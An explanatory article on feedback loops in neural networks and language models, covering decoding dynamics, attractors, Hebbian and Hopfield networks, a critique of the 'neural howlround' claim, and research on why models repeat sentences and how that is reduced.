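# Feedback loops and self-reinforcing outputs in neural networks and generative AI

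## How a feedback loop amplifies, settles or locks in

In a feedback loop, a system's output affects its later input or training. Neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image generators, are part of several such loops. A chatbot computes its next word from input that includes its own earlier sentences. Developers train new models on text that older models wrote, and on the scores that people or other programs gave to a model's answers. People who talk to a chatbot pick up some of its phrases and opinions and repeat them in their next message.

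Much of this feedback is harmless, and some is necessary, because a model could not finish a sentence without access to what it had just written. Feedback causes problems when it strengthens whatever was already strong, since the output can then sustain itself while becoming less varied. For example, a sentence that has appeared twice becomes more likely to appear a third time, which is called the self-reinforcement effect. In model collapse, a series of models loses rare cases and accuracy as each one learns from the previous one's output. These effects have quite different mechanisms, but a few ideas from the mathematics of step-by-step change apply to all of them.

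### How a language model learns and writes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. The input enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, each of which combines the values it receives according to its weights. The temporary values produced along the way are called activations. The same weights produce different activations for different inputs.

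A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each run of the network yields about 50,000 probabilities. To set the network's weights, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size, L is the average of −log p over the tokens that came next, and p is the probability the network gave each of them. During this first stage, all the input comes from the training collection, so the network's output is not fed back into it.

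Generation closes the loop. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes it as a rule with two parts. The context sₙ is the text the model can read at that moment, including whatever it has already written. From it the network computes a score for every token, z(sₙ), and the program draws the next token at random:

yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax(z(sₙ) / T),  then  sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁).

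Softmax gives each token a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T, the temperature, sets how much chance affects the choice. If one token's score is one unit higher than another's, the odds in its favour are 2.7 to 1 at T = 1 and 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The chosen token then joins the context and the calculation runs again on the longer text, so every later token depends on it, even if it was an odd word picked by chance.

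Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the sum of −p ln p over all the options, measured in nats. When entropy is near zero, one outcome is almost certain, and at its maximum, all outcomes are equally likely. Farid found that text from small models stopped being coherent at an entropy of around 2.3 to 3.1 nats, equivalent to an even choice among roughly 10 to 22 tokens. At a temperature of 2, entropy reached 10.3 nats, close to an even choice over the entire vocabulary. In self-reinforcing output, entropy instead drops towards zero.

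None of this changes the weights, which normally stay fixed once a model is in use. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, call this arrangement "train then deploy". *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason for it. Benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs all refer to one specific set of weights, and changing the weights puts them all in doubt. Interventions inside a running model can also leave the weights unchanged. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, steers models by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer.

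A chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation, so a loop within one conversation must run through the context or the activations. If the chatbot's answers grow more insistent over twenty messages, the text added to the context has changed its activations. A new conversation starts without that history, unless the product saves notes from one conversation to the next.

There are a growing number of exceptions. Feng and colleagues update a chosen subset of weights while the model is in use, a technique called test-time training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, counted 87 papers in this line of work and describes the division between training and use as giving way to a continuum of update speeds. A workable test, from *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), is whether anything from a query is written back into the system after the query ends, and usually nothing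 is.

### Gain, fixed points and attractors

In positive feedback, the return path pushes a change further in the direction it already had. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, for example, each sound comes out louder than it went in and then goes in again, until the room fills with a howl. Pointing a camera at its own monitor does the same with light. Boutet de Monvel (2026), in *Model Collapse*, traces the artistic use of that trick back to the opening titles of *Doctor Who* in 1963. Negative feedback pushes against the change, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because the room has warmed.

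The terms "positive" and "negative" don't mean that a feedback loop is good or bad, although people often read them that way. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) cites work that calls a loop "negative" because prison cuts people off from finance and so leads to more reoffending. An engineer would call that loop positive because it reinforces itself.

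Whether a disturbance grows depends on the gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small change. With a gain of 1.5, a disturbance of one unit becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4. With a gain of 0.75, it becomes 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and fades, even though the feedback is still positive. Growth also has limits. A loudspeaker has a maximum volume, and a probability cannot exceed one. Pagan and colleagues note that such saturation can stabilise a positive loop that would otherwise grow without bound, which is why the howl stays steady at its maximum volume.

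A fixed point is a state that the loop returns unchanged. If the gain there is below one in magnitude, small disturbances die away and the fixed point is an attractor. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that the system moves towards from many starting points. If the gain is above one in magnitude, even small disturbances grow and move the system away from the fixed point.

### A loop with two answers

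Suppose a program can give one of two answers, and let p be the probability of the first. After each round the probability becomes

p' = sigmoid(a + k·p),  where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The strength of the feedback is k, and a is a constant lean towards one answer or the other. The equation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of any real system.

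With a = −3 and k = 6, the loop has three fixed points, which are values of p that it returns unchanged. They are near 0.07, at 0.5 and near 0.93. The gain at a fixed point is the slope of the curve there, k·p·(1 − p). At 0.5 the gain is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so small differences from that point grow with each pass. At the outer two it is about 0.39, so small differences shrink. The outer points are therefore attractors, and 0.5 is the tipping point between them. With a = −1.5 and k = 3, the only fixed point is 0.5, and the gain there is 0.75, so p settles at 0.5.

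| Round | k = 6, from 0.45 | k = 6, from 0.55 | k = 3, from 0.45 | k = 3, from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the strong loop, a gap of 0.10 between the two answers' probabilities widens to about 0.85 after ten rounds, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.69 nats to about 0.26. The two answers differ only in their starting probabilities. Under the weak loop, each round removes roughly a quarter of the gap, and even a starting probability of 0.05 or 0.95 would end in the middle.

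The weak loop can still amplify a small, lasting push considerably without running away. If a rises from −1.5 to −1.4 and stays there, the first round moves p from 0.5 to 0.525. That shift feeds back each round until p settles near 0.595, almost four times as far from 0.5 as after the first round. For small pushes, the multiplier is 1/(1 − gain), which is four here.

A loop can also lock in, so that removing whatever started the change need not undo it. Engineers call this hysteresis. Suppose k = 6 again, p starts at 0.07, and a rises slowly from −3. At first p rises only gradually, to about 0.21. Once a passes −2.58, the low fixed point vanishes and p climbs to about 0.96. Returning a to −3 lowers p only to 0.93, and a has to fall below −3.42 before p drops back to a low value.

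Negative feedback can also make the loop unstable if it is strong enough. With a = 3 and k = −6, the loop overshoots. Starting from 0.55, p moves to 0.43, then 0.61, then 0.34, and ends up alternating permanently between 0.07 and 0.93, so the attractor is a cycle of two states.

The same equation appears in simplified analyses of real networks. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, studied what happens when a model receives a blend of two tokens at each step. If the network carried the blend through in exact proportion, the first token's share would follow the rule above, with the change of regime at k = 4 when neither token has a built-in advantage. Backour then measured the strength of the feedback in two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, over 50 steps on 1,000 test items. The feedback was mostly above the threshold, and blends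 that started just either side of an even split moved to opposite extremes. When Backour scaled the measured feedback down past the threshold, the two blends converged. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that set-up, but the experiment imposed the proportional blending, and an ordinary chatbot commits to one token at a time.

In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, Kiselev (2026) derives a similar threshold for training. A mixture-of-experts network contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to one or a few of them. If each selection makes an expert more likely to be selected again, an even split between two experts lasts only while this reinforcement stays below a critical strength. Above that, one expert receives most of the inputs. Developers counter this with a penalty on uneven load, which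 acts as negative feedback. In Kiselev's small trained example, the penalty had almost no effect until it passed a certain size, after which it reduced the imbalance substantially.

Text is harder to treat this way than a single probability. The context grows with every token, so a conversation never returns to exactly the same state. Farid therefore applies the idea of an attractor only to the most recent tokens of generated text. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) treats claims about which starting points lead to which attractor as more fragile for language models than for systems whose rule of change is known directly. A loop may also follow none of the patterns in the table. Jones held the prompt fixed and fed a model the probability-weighted average of its possible next tokens. In one mapped region of temperatures and steering strengths, 30 per cent of the settings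 passed a test for chaos, meaning that the output neither settles nor repeats and tiny differences keep growing.

### What comes back, and how fast

Output feeds back fastest through text in the context. One pass through the loop takes a single token, which is a fraction of a second, or a single message when two chatbots talk to each other. The output may be added to the earlier text, replace it, or come back as the other side's turn in a dialogue. This route changes only the model's activations.

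In reinforcement learning, a training program samples a model's outputs, scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring outputs more probable, which affects every later user of that model. This cycle can repeat many times within one training run. It takes longer when it depends on live users, though sometimes not much longer. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its code-completion model and collect the data for the next training step, and considered that fast for the industry.

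Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced, feeds back only when someone trains the next model on it. Each cycle typically takes months. By then, the outputs may have passed through websites, filters and other people's datasets, so developers cannot always tell which text is synthetic.

Human behaviour is the least regular route, since a user may repeat a chatbot's suggestion within a minute, while a habit of speech may take years to spread. People can also complete a feedback loop by leaving. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognition that works worse for non-native speakers, who give up on the product as a result. New training data then come from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. The people who stay also feed the other routes by typing the next message, rating answers and publishing text that later models learn from.

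## Can an over-strengthened pathway trap a network in its own output?

A model may keep returning to the same subject because some pathway inside it has grown too strong. This happens in a few simple networks, where using a connection strengthens it and a stronger connection then gets more use. Drake (2025) made a similar claim about chatbots in *‘Neural howlround’ in large language models*, but it is much harder to defend because a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during use.

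### Connections that strengthen with use

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them becomes more effective. The popular summary is "neurons that fire together wire together". For an artificial network, the simplest version of the rule is

Δw = η·x·y,

where x is the activity of the sending unit, y is the activity of the receiving unit, w is the strength of the connection and η is a small step size. The rule contains no correct answer and no measure of error, so nothing in it tells a connection to stop growing.

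The weight grows without limit because y depends on w. Suppose a unit has a single input, so that y = w·x, with x = 1 and η = 0.1. Each step then multiplies w by 1.1, and a weight that starts at 0.5 exceeds 58 after fifty steps. Adding inputs doesn't stop the growth. Lecture slides from MIT show that the sum of the squared weights grows at a rate proportional to y², which is never negative.

Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, added a term that makes the weights leak away faster when the output is strong:

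Δw = η·y·(x − y·w).

In the single-input example, the weight now settles at 1. The gain at that weight is 0.8, so small disturbances shrink, but at a weight of zero it is still 1.1, so they grow. With many inputs, the sum of the squared weights stays close to one. Oja derived the rule from a cruder method that rescales the weight vector to a fixed length after every step. Oja suggested that a real neuron might have a similar limit because its connections compete for scarce resources such as receptor molecules.

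Oja's rule limits the total weight but doesn't spread it evenly. The weights line up with the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the input, known as its principal component. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that the weights don't settle on a weaker pattern because any small shift towards a stronger one grows on average. If two inputs fluctuate independently around zero and one has 10 per cent more variance, nearly all the weight eventually ends up on that one. Normalisation therefore stops the weights from growing without limit but still leaves a single pattern dominant. This result is for one simple unit, and *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) notes that Oja's rule is difficult to apply directly to networks with many layers.

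### Stored patterns as attractors

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used Hebbian strengthening to build a memory. Every unit in a Hopfield network connects to every other, and each is either on (+1) or off (−1). The network stores a pattern by raising the weight between any two units that have the same value in it and lowering the weight between any two that differ. The weights then stay fixed. During recall, the network starts from some arrangement of values and updates one randomly chosen unit at a time, setting it to the sign of the sum of its weighted inputs.

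Each change of value lowers the network's energy, E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where s is the value of a unit. A network with a finite number of states can't keep lowering its energy for ever, so it comes to rest. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, explain where it comes to rest by measuring the overlap between the current state and each stored pattern, which is one for a perfect match and zero for no relation. Each stored pattern pushes every unit towards the value that unit has in the pattern, with a force equal to the overlap. If 80 per cent of the units match one stored pattern, its overlap is 0.6. The overlaps with unrelated patterns are near zero, so almost every unit moves towards its value in the first pattern and the remaining errors disappear.

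The same feedback can sustain a pattern that was never stored. One example is a mixture of three unrelated memories, in which each unit takes the value that at least two of them share. This mixture overlaps with all three memories by about 0.5, so they influence each unit with equal strength and the unit keeps the majority value. Yampolskaya and Mehta describe mixtures like this as the most common false attractors. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five memories, about 85 per cent of random starts ended in a stored memory or its mirror image, 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the rest stopped very close to a memory. Recall became seriously unreliable above about 0.15 memories per unit.

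In *Capacity of strong attractor patterns to model behavioural and cognitive prototypes*, Edalat analysed networks that store one pattern several times, a close equivalent of an over-strengthened pathway. Storing a pattern d times multiplies its influence by d. Edalat calculated that such a pattern remains retrievable at more than d² times the normal limit of 0.138 patterns per unit. In a network of 1,000 units, an ordinary pattern fails at around 138 stored patterns, while one stored three times remains retrievable beyond 1,240. With a lighter load, the repeated pattern also withstands d times as much random noise as an ordinary one. The copies need not be identical. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) found that attractors grew stronger with the number of similar examples and with how well those examples agreed.

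These networks can get trapped even though their weights don't change during recall. Storing a pattern creates an attractor that the activations fall into during recall, but repeated recall doesn't deepen it. Something similar could in principle happen in a language model whose training had strengthened one response too much. Yampolskaya and Mehta point to a close relationship between newer Hopfield networks and transformers, the design behind most language models. But the comparison is limited because a transformer's attention layers compare the current token with patterns computed from the context, which change with every conversation.

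### Strengthened links that confine activity

In a different kind of model, connections keep changing while activity passes through them. *Activity propagation with Hebbian learning* (Engedal, Juhász and Kovács, 2025; published in *Communications Physics* in April 2026) simulates this on lines and grids of sites that are either active or inactive. An active site can switch itself off or try to activate a neighbour, and it tries to activate a neighbour λ times as often as it switches off. It chooses among its neighbours in proportion to the weights of its links to them. Each successful activation multiplies a link's weight by r, which strengthens the link if r is above one and weakens it if r is below one. Depending on the version of the model, this change applies to the link from the source to its target, the link back, or both.

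Each site's total rate of attempts stayed constant, so it could use one link more only by using the others less. Engedal and colleagues note that without some such limit, Hebbian learning is generally unstable, and all the rates either climb to their maximum or decay to zero.

Strengthening stopped activity from spreading. When both links between two sites grew stronger, activity kept passing between those sites instead of to their other neighbours, so it stayed local. When only the outgoing link grew, and by a large amount, each site could pass activity only in the first direction that had worked. The activity wandered across the grid until it reached a site it had used before, and then repeated the same loop. Engedal and colleagues compare this to an ant mill, in which ants follow one another's scent trail in a loop until they die of exhaustion. Large loops were rare, but at high values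 of λ they could last an extremely long time.

Weakening links often had the opposite effect, but the result depended on which link changed. On a two-dimensional grid without learning, activity needs a λ of about 1.65 to keep spreading. Weakening both links after each activation lowered that threshold to 1.40. Weakening only the outgoing link raised it slightly, to 1.68, and on a one-dimensional line raised it from 3.30 to as much as 8.13.

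*Positive Feedback Traps New Ideas*, Neuroscience News' version of Northwestern University's press release, omits this detail. It presents the study as evidence about echo chambers and advises people who want to spread an idea to seek out less familiar contacts. The main text of the preprint doesn't mention echo chambers. The model doesn't include opinions or trust, and the team hasn't yet tested its predictions on real-world networks. The model does show that a reinforced path can trap activity, provided that each use changes the path.

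### Neural howlround

Drake, an independent researcher, wrote in April 2025 that excessive reinforcement of certain pathways leads to an "echo chamber" effect in which some outputs reinforce themselves. Drake attributes this claim to research on "biased salience weighting" but cites none. The paper lists only two references, and Drake cites one of them, a 2016 study of gender bias in the numerical representations of words, for a statement about model collapse.

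Drake describes what he presents as a separate failure, recursive internal salience misreinforcement, which he also calls "neural howlround" after the howl of audio feedback. By Drake's definition, certain heavily weighted inputs come to dominate an AI agent's internal state while it is in use, until its responses become fixed and resist correction. Unlike model collapse, this does not require a second round of training, and Drake argues that it can start without any bias in the training data. Watters, in *The Machinery of Feedback*, later uses "howlround" differently, for a loop between a chatbot and a user in which the chatbot returns the user's own ideas in magnified form.

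The evidence comes from two ChatGPT conversations. After a long chat reached its length limit, Drake uploaded the text to a ChatGPT project, added an instruction to "build on" it, and started two new chats. The first, which Drake calls agent A, ignored the opening question and continued discussing warp field mechanics, a topic from the old chat. Later its sentences grew shorter and the program began to freeze. The second, agent N, related almost everything to recursion, another topic from the old chat. Both recovered as soon as Drake removed the file and the instruction. Drake proposes that ChatGPT reprocessed the instruction at every turn, which made the subjects in the file more important each time.

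Parts of this account are doubtful. Repeated activation can't have strengthened the weights, because nothing in an ordinary chat updates them. The immediate recovery also points to the context as the cause, since deleting a file would not undo a change to the weights. Rereading an instruction doesn't produce growth by itself either. In the two-answer loop from the previous section, an unchanging instruction is part of the constant lean, a. Growth would need something that accumulates, such as the agents' own replies about recursion or extra copies of the instruction.

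It isn't clear that there was a self-sustaining loop. The fixation stopped after Drake deleted the file, although the agents' earlier replies presumably remained in the conversation. If those replies had been enough to sustain it, it should have continued. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot talked about recursion because it was told to build on a document about recursion, though its own replies may have amplified the effect. An ordinary software fault could explain the freezing.

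Drake gives considerable weight to what the agents said afterwards. A described a "hall of mirrors" and N a "mirror maze", and Drake takes the similarity as a sign of the same underlying failure. But both chats ran on the same product with the same uploaded text, so similar metaphors are to be expected. N also used the term "neural howlround" and called Drake's paper "brilliant", so the theory had evidently already come up in the conversation. Even without that prompting, a language model's description of its inner workings would be weak evidence.

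### The proposed correction

Drake's remedy is an "attenuator" that is supposed to reduce an excessive salience weight, W, while the agent is running. W lies between 0 and 1, but the paper doesn't identify it with any measurable quantity in a language model. Leaving out some optional tuning factors, the correction is

β = τₐ·e^(−γW) + τᵦ·φ(W) + τ꜀·ln(1 + W),  then  W_new = W·(1 − β).

The three τ terms are gates that open as W rises. The function φ(W) is ln(1/W + √(1/W²) − 2), which simplifies to ln(2/W − 2). As W approaches one, the quantity inside the logarithm approaches zero and φ falls towards minus infinity. This makes β negative, and subtracting a negative β increases the weight. With all the gates fully open and γ = 1, the formula as printed gives these results:

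| W before | β | W after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | −0.46 | 1.31 |
| 0.95 | −1.20 | 2.09 |
| 0.995 | −3.54 | 4.52 |

Above about 0.85, the correction increases the weights it is meant to reduce. It also raises them above one, where φ has no real value, so the program couldn't calculate a second correction.

Partly closed gates don't solve the problem. Drake recommends thresholds of 0.625, 0.775 and 0.875, so at W = 0.995 every gate is at least half open, however gradually it opens. Even the most favourable combination gives a β of about −1.2. Reversing the sign in the last step would turn 0.995 into roughly −2.5, which is no better. Drake does warn that a badly tuned attenuator could strengthen heavy weights, but attributes this to the third term, which in fact pushes β upwards. Drake also acknowledges that the attenuator is theoretical and that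 nobody has yet tried it in a working system.

### Versions that experiments can test

Testing the pathway idea requires specifying what gets stronger and when. Training can strengthen a response, for example by rewarding it, and the change lasts. If this is the cause, the model should favour that response in new conversations with different users, and copies saved before and after the training should respond differently to the same prompt.

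A second possibility is that a circuit stays unchanged but dominates the output once the context becomes repetitive. Induction heads are the obvious candidates, because they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. If so, starting a new conversation should stop the repetition, and disabling the circuit should reduce it even in the same context.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) measured how often models get stuck in loops when they write out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on about 17 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition set and 92 per cent of those in a test called LoopBench. Qwen3-8B looped on 3 and 36 per cent respectively. Both models looped far more often on LoopBench, so the input matters a great deal even when the weights are the same. The difference between the models shows that their weights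 or design matter too, though these measurements do not identify the circuit responsible.

Drake's set-up suggests an experiment on the third version, in which a system stores its output and reads it later. A researcher could start many new chats, giving some both the old transcript and the instruction to build on it, some only one of the two, and some neither. People who didn't know which chats were which would score how much of each reply concerned the old topics. If the share stayed level from turn to turn, a constant influence from the transcript file would be enough to explain it. If it kept rising, and stayed high after the researcher deleted the file, the chat's own replies would be sustaining the fixation.

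## Why a repeated sentence becomes likelier to be repeated

The self-reinforcement of repeated sentences has been measured many times, unlike neural howlround. Under greedy decoding, many models write a few sensible sentences and then keep repeating one of them. People almost never write like this. In Wikitext-103, a collection of more than 100 million words from Wikipedia articles, only about 0.02 per cent of sentences repeat the one before.

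### What one repetition does to the next

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how such a loop builds up. Their example is the sentence "I love oranges". Many words could follow "I love", so "oranges" has only a modest probability. After "I love oranges. I love", its probability is usually higher because the context now includes an example of how the sentence ended.

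The team trained a model with 750 million weights on Wikitext-103, then gave it contexts in which one sentence appeared up to 100 times in a row. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. For each copy they recorded the average probability of its tokens, the share of tokens that had become more probable than in the first copy, and the share that had also become the model's top choice.

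A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of the tokens, even in the random strings. With further copies, all three measures kept rising until they levelled off. The model must therefore be using much more of the context than the previous word. If each word depended only on the one before it, as an earlier theory of repetition assumed, the tenth copy would be no more likely than the second.

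The probability of repetition reached its maximum sooner for sentences that were more probable to begin with, and sooner for text from books and Wikipedia than for random strings. Greedy decoding picks the model's most probable token at each step, so the sentences it produces are unusually probable and therefore more likely to be repeated.

A sentence repeats only if every token in it does, so small changes in token probability can greatly change the chance of a repeat. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the chance of a complete repeat is about one in 1,000. At 0.95 per token it is about 60 per cent, and at 0.99 it is about 90 per cent.

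In this experiment the researchers supplied the copies themselves, so they measured the model's response to repetition without feeding its own output back to it. In greedy decoding, the output is fed back and the top-ranked token is always chosen. Once every token of the sentence ranks first, the sentence must repeat, and each new copy tends to strengthen that ranking.

### Sampling and retraining

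The simplest remedy is to draw tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value p. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps because the sentences it produces are less probable to begin with, so they reinforce themselves less, and because each draw can pick a token that departs from the repeated sentence.

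The chance that nucleus sampling will break a loop can disappear once the loop is strong. With p set to 0.9, a token with a probability above 0.9 is the only candidate, so nucleus sampling makes the same choice as greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling works best if it breaks the pattern early.

Xu and colleagues also developed a training remedy called DITTO, which teaches a model to make each further copy less likely. They took a sentence from the training text, repeated it until it filled the model's input, and penalised the model with

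loss = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ·pₙ₋₁|),

where pₙ is a token's probability in the nth copy and λ is a chosen fraction, usually 0.5. If a token had a probability of 0.8 in one copy, the loss is zero only if its probability drops to 0.4 in the next. Staying at 0.8 gives a loss of 0.51, and rising to 0.9 gives 0.69. The team mixed this training equally with ordinary text, so that the model would still repeat names and set phrases where it should.

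When they ran the repetition experiment again, the probabilities now fell quickly with each copy of the sentence, but still rose in models trained with two older remedies. One of these, unlikelihood training, penalises tokens that have already appeared in the context. The table shows how the methods performed when the models continued Wikipedia passages. MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of texts resembles human writing.

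| Training | Decoding | Repeated four-word sequences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 44.2% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood | Greedy | 7.6% | 0.48 |
| DITTO | Greedy | 22.0% | 0.77 |
| Ordinary | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 1.4% | 0.94 |
| DITTO | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 1.0% | 0.96 |

The figure for human text is 1.1 per cent. Under greedy decoding, unlikelihood training removed more repetition than DITTO, but its text often had little to do with the passage it was supposed to continue. Sampling from the ordinary model did better than either method. DITTO is therefore most useful when a program has to use greedy decoding, for instance to give the same answer every time. It also helped somewhat with nucleus sampling, where human judges preferred its text to the ordinary model's in 65 per cent of comparisons.

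### Do models learn repetition from their training text?

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) instead attributes models' repetition to repetitive training text. Human writing is full of recurring names and phrases, even if the same sentence rarely appears twice in a row. The team sorted the text in each of five datasets by its share of repeated word pairs, divided it into six parts of equal length and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within every dataset, the models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. They amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

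The team then tried repetition dropout, their method of hiding repeated phrases during training. The phrases stay in the text, but the model often can't use them to predict what comes next. On Wikitext-103, this reduced the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output from 47 to 10 per cent. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words instead reduced it only to 38 per cent.

Some older remedies also seem to work by targeting repetition. Penalising every word that has already appeared in the context reduced the share to 12 per cent. When the penalty applied only to repeated phrases, about a fifth of the words, the share still fell to 18 per cent, compared with 23 per cent when it applied to an equally large random selection of words.

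DITTO did poorly in the same comparison. It reduced repeated word pairs only from 47 to 44 per cent. Repeated four-word sequences fell from 33 to 28 per cent, whereas Xu and colleagues had halved them. The teams used different model set-ups and output lengths, which may explain some of the gap, but DITTO's benefit looks less dependable than the original results suggested.

Li and colleagues conclude that the self-reinforcement effect is a by-product of learning from repetitive text. The two explanations are compatible. Training text contains so few whole-sentence loops that a model is unlikely to learn them by imitation, but it can learn that a phrase which has appeared once is likely to appear again, and then keep applying that rule to its own output. Repetition dropout fits this account well, since it leaves the training text unchanged and only makes copying harder to learn.

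Copying helps with ordinary prediction, too. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier appearances of repeated words from a trained model, the probability of words tied to the topic dropped noticeably, while that of grammatical words such as "the" barely changed. Repetition dropout also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting real text, from 22 to 28.

Larger models tend to repeat themselves less. In the OPT family of models, repetition fell steeply up to 6.7 billion weights and then levelled off, though the 66-billion-weight model still repeated itself a great deal. Further training can also reduce repetition. Under greedy decoding, Llama-2-7B repeated 48 per cent of its word pairs, but only 15 per cent after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. After training on a more repetitive set made from Wikipedia, it repeated 54 per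 cent. The two sets differ in other ways, so the amount of repetition in them may not explain the whole difference in results.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot loops. But looping remains a problem in reasoning models, as results on LoopBench show.

### How an induction head copies

Language models move information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each position, a head compares the current token with earlier ones, gives each earlier position a weight, and passes on information mainly from those with the highest weights. Induction heads use these weights to find what to copy.

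Suppose the context is A B C A B, and the model has to predict the sixth token. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each position a record of the token before it, so position 3 holds both C and the information that B came just before. At position 5, where the current token is B, the induction head gives a high weight to positions whose record matches B. Position 3 matches, so the head raises the score of C.

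If the program picks C, the context becomes A B C A B C. The head then finds the earlier C and promotes A, the token that came after it. After A it promotes B, then C again, so the same rule can keep the cycle going indefinitely. Each cycle also adds another matching position with the same continuation.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that this rule should work for any token at any position. That would explain why even random strings reinforce themselves, since the rule doesn't depend on the text having any meaning. They also cite newer evidence that induction heads belong to wider circuits in which many components contribute.

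The same mechanism may explain why likely sentences start repeating in a loop sooner. An induction head adds to a token's score, but other parts of the network contribute too. If copying adds 3 to the score, a token with a probability of 0.2 would rise to 0.83 and probably rank first, while one that started at 0.001 would only reach 0.02.

### Neurons and features linked to repetition

Besides attention heads, each layer has a part that processes each position separately. Researchers usually call its individual activations neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights. They then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the next 30.

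Only a few neurons showed a large increase in activation, and the strongest became more active as the repetition went on. Most of them were in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers. In Gemma-2B, some layers with many repetition neurons also had many induction heads. Their distributions across layers didn't match closely in Pythia-2.8B or Llama-3.2-3B, so repetition neurons probably do more than pass on the induction heads' signal.

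Setting these neurons to zero after repetition began reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings. This was a larger reduction than setting random neurons to zero produced, but most loops continued.

Hiraoka and Inui also boosted the neurons while the models were writing text that would not otherwise have looped, and more of it became repetitive. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence about kitchen sinks and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. Boosting random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so some of the effect may come from any disturbance to the network.

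A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them by expressing a layer's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), Yao, Yang and colleagues applied existing autoencoders to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They boosted one feature at a time and labelled it a repetition feature if the resulting text scored at least 0.4 on a measure of repeated words.

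Boosting all the repetition features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the repetition score from 0.28 to 0.62 on questions that asked for lists. This is weak evidence, because the team had selected the features for that effect. Suppressing them, which is a better test, lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.19. On everyday factual questions, where there was less repetition to remove, suppression lowered the score only from 0.19 to 0.17.

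The measure counts single words, so it can't distinguish a loop from a text that keeps mentioning the same person. The features that turned up in more than one dataset mostly concerned names, times and mathematics, so some of them may represent subjects that naturally lead to repeated words.

### Loops with the same words and different causes

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, argue that more than one mechanism produces loops. They gave Pythia-1.4B, an open research model with 1.4 billion weights, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written texts and had it continue them with greedy decoding. It looped in 82 per cent of cases. On a smaller set of 1,000 texts, the 70-million-weight version looped in 99 per cent of cases and the 6.9-billion-weight version in 83 per cent.

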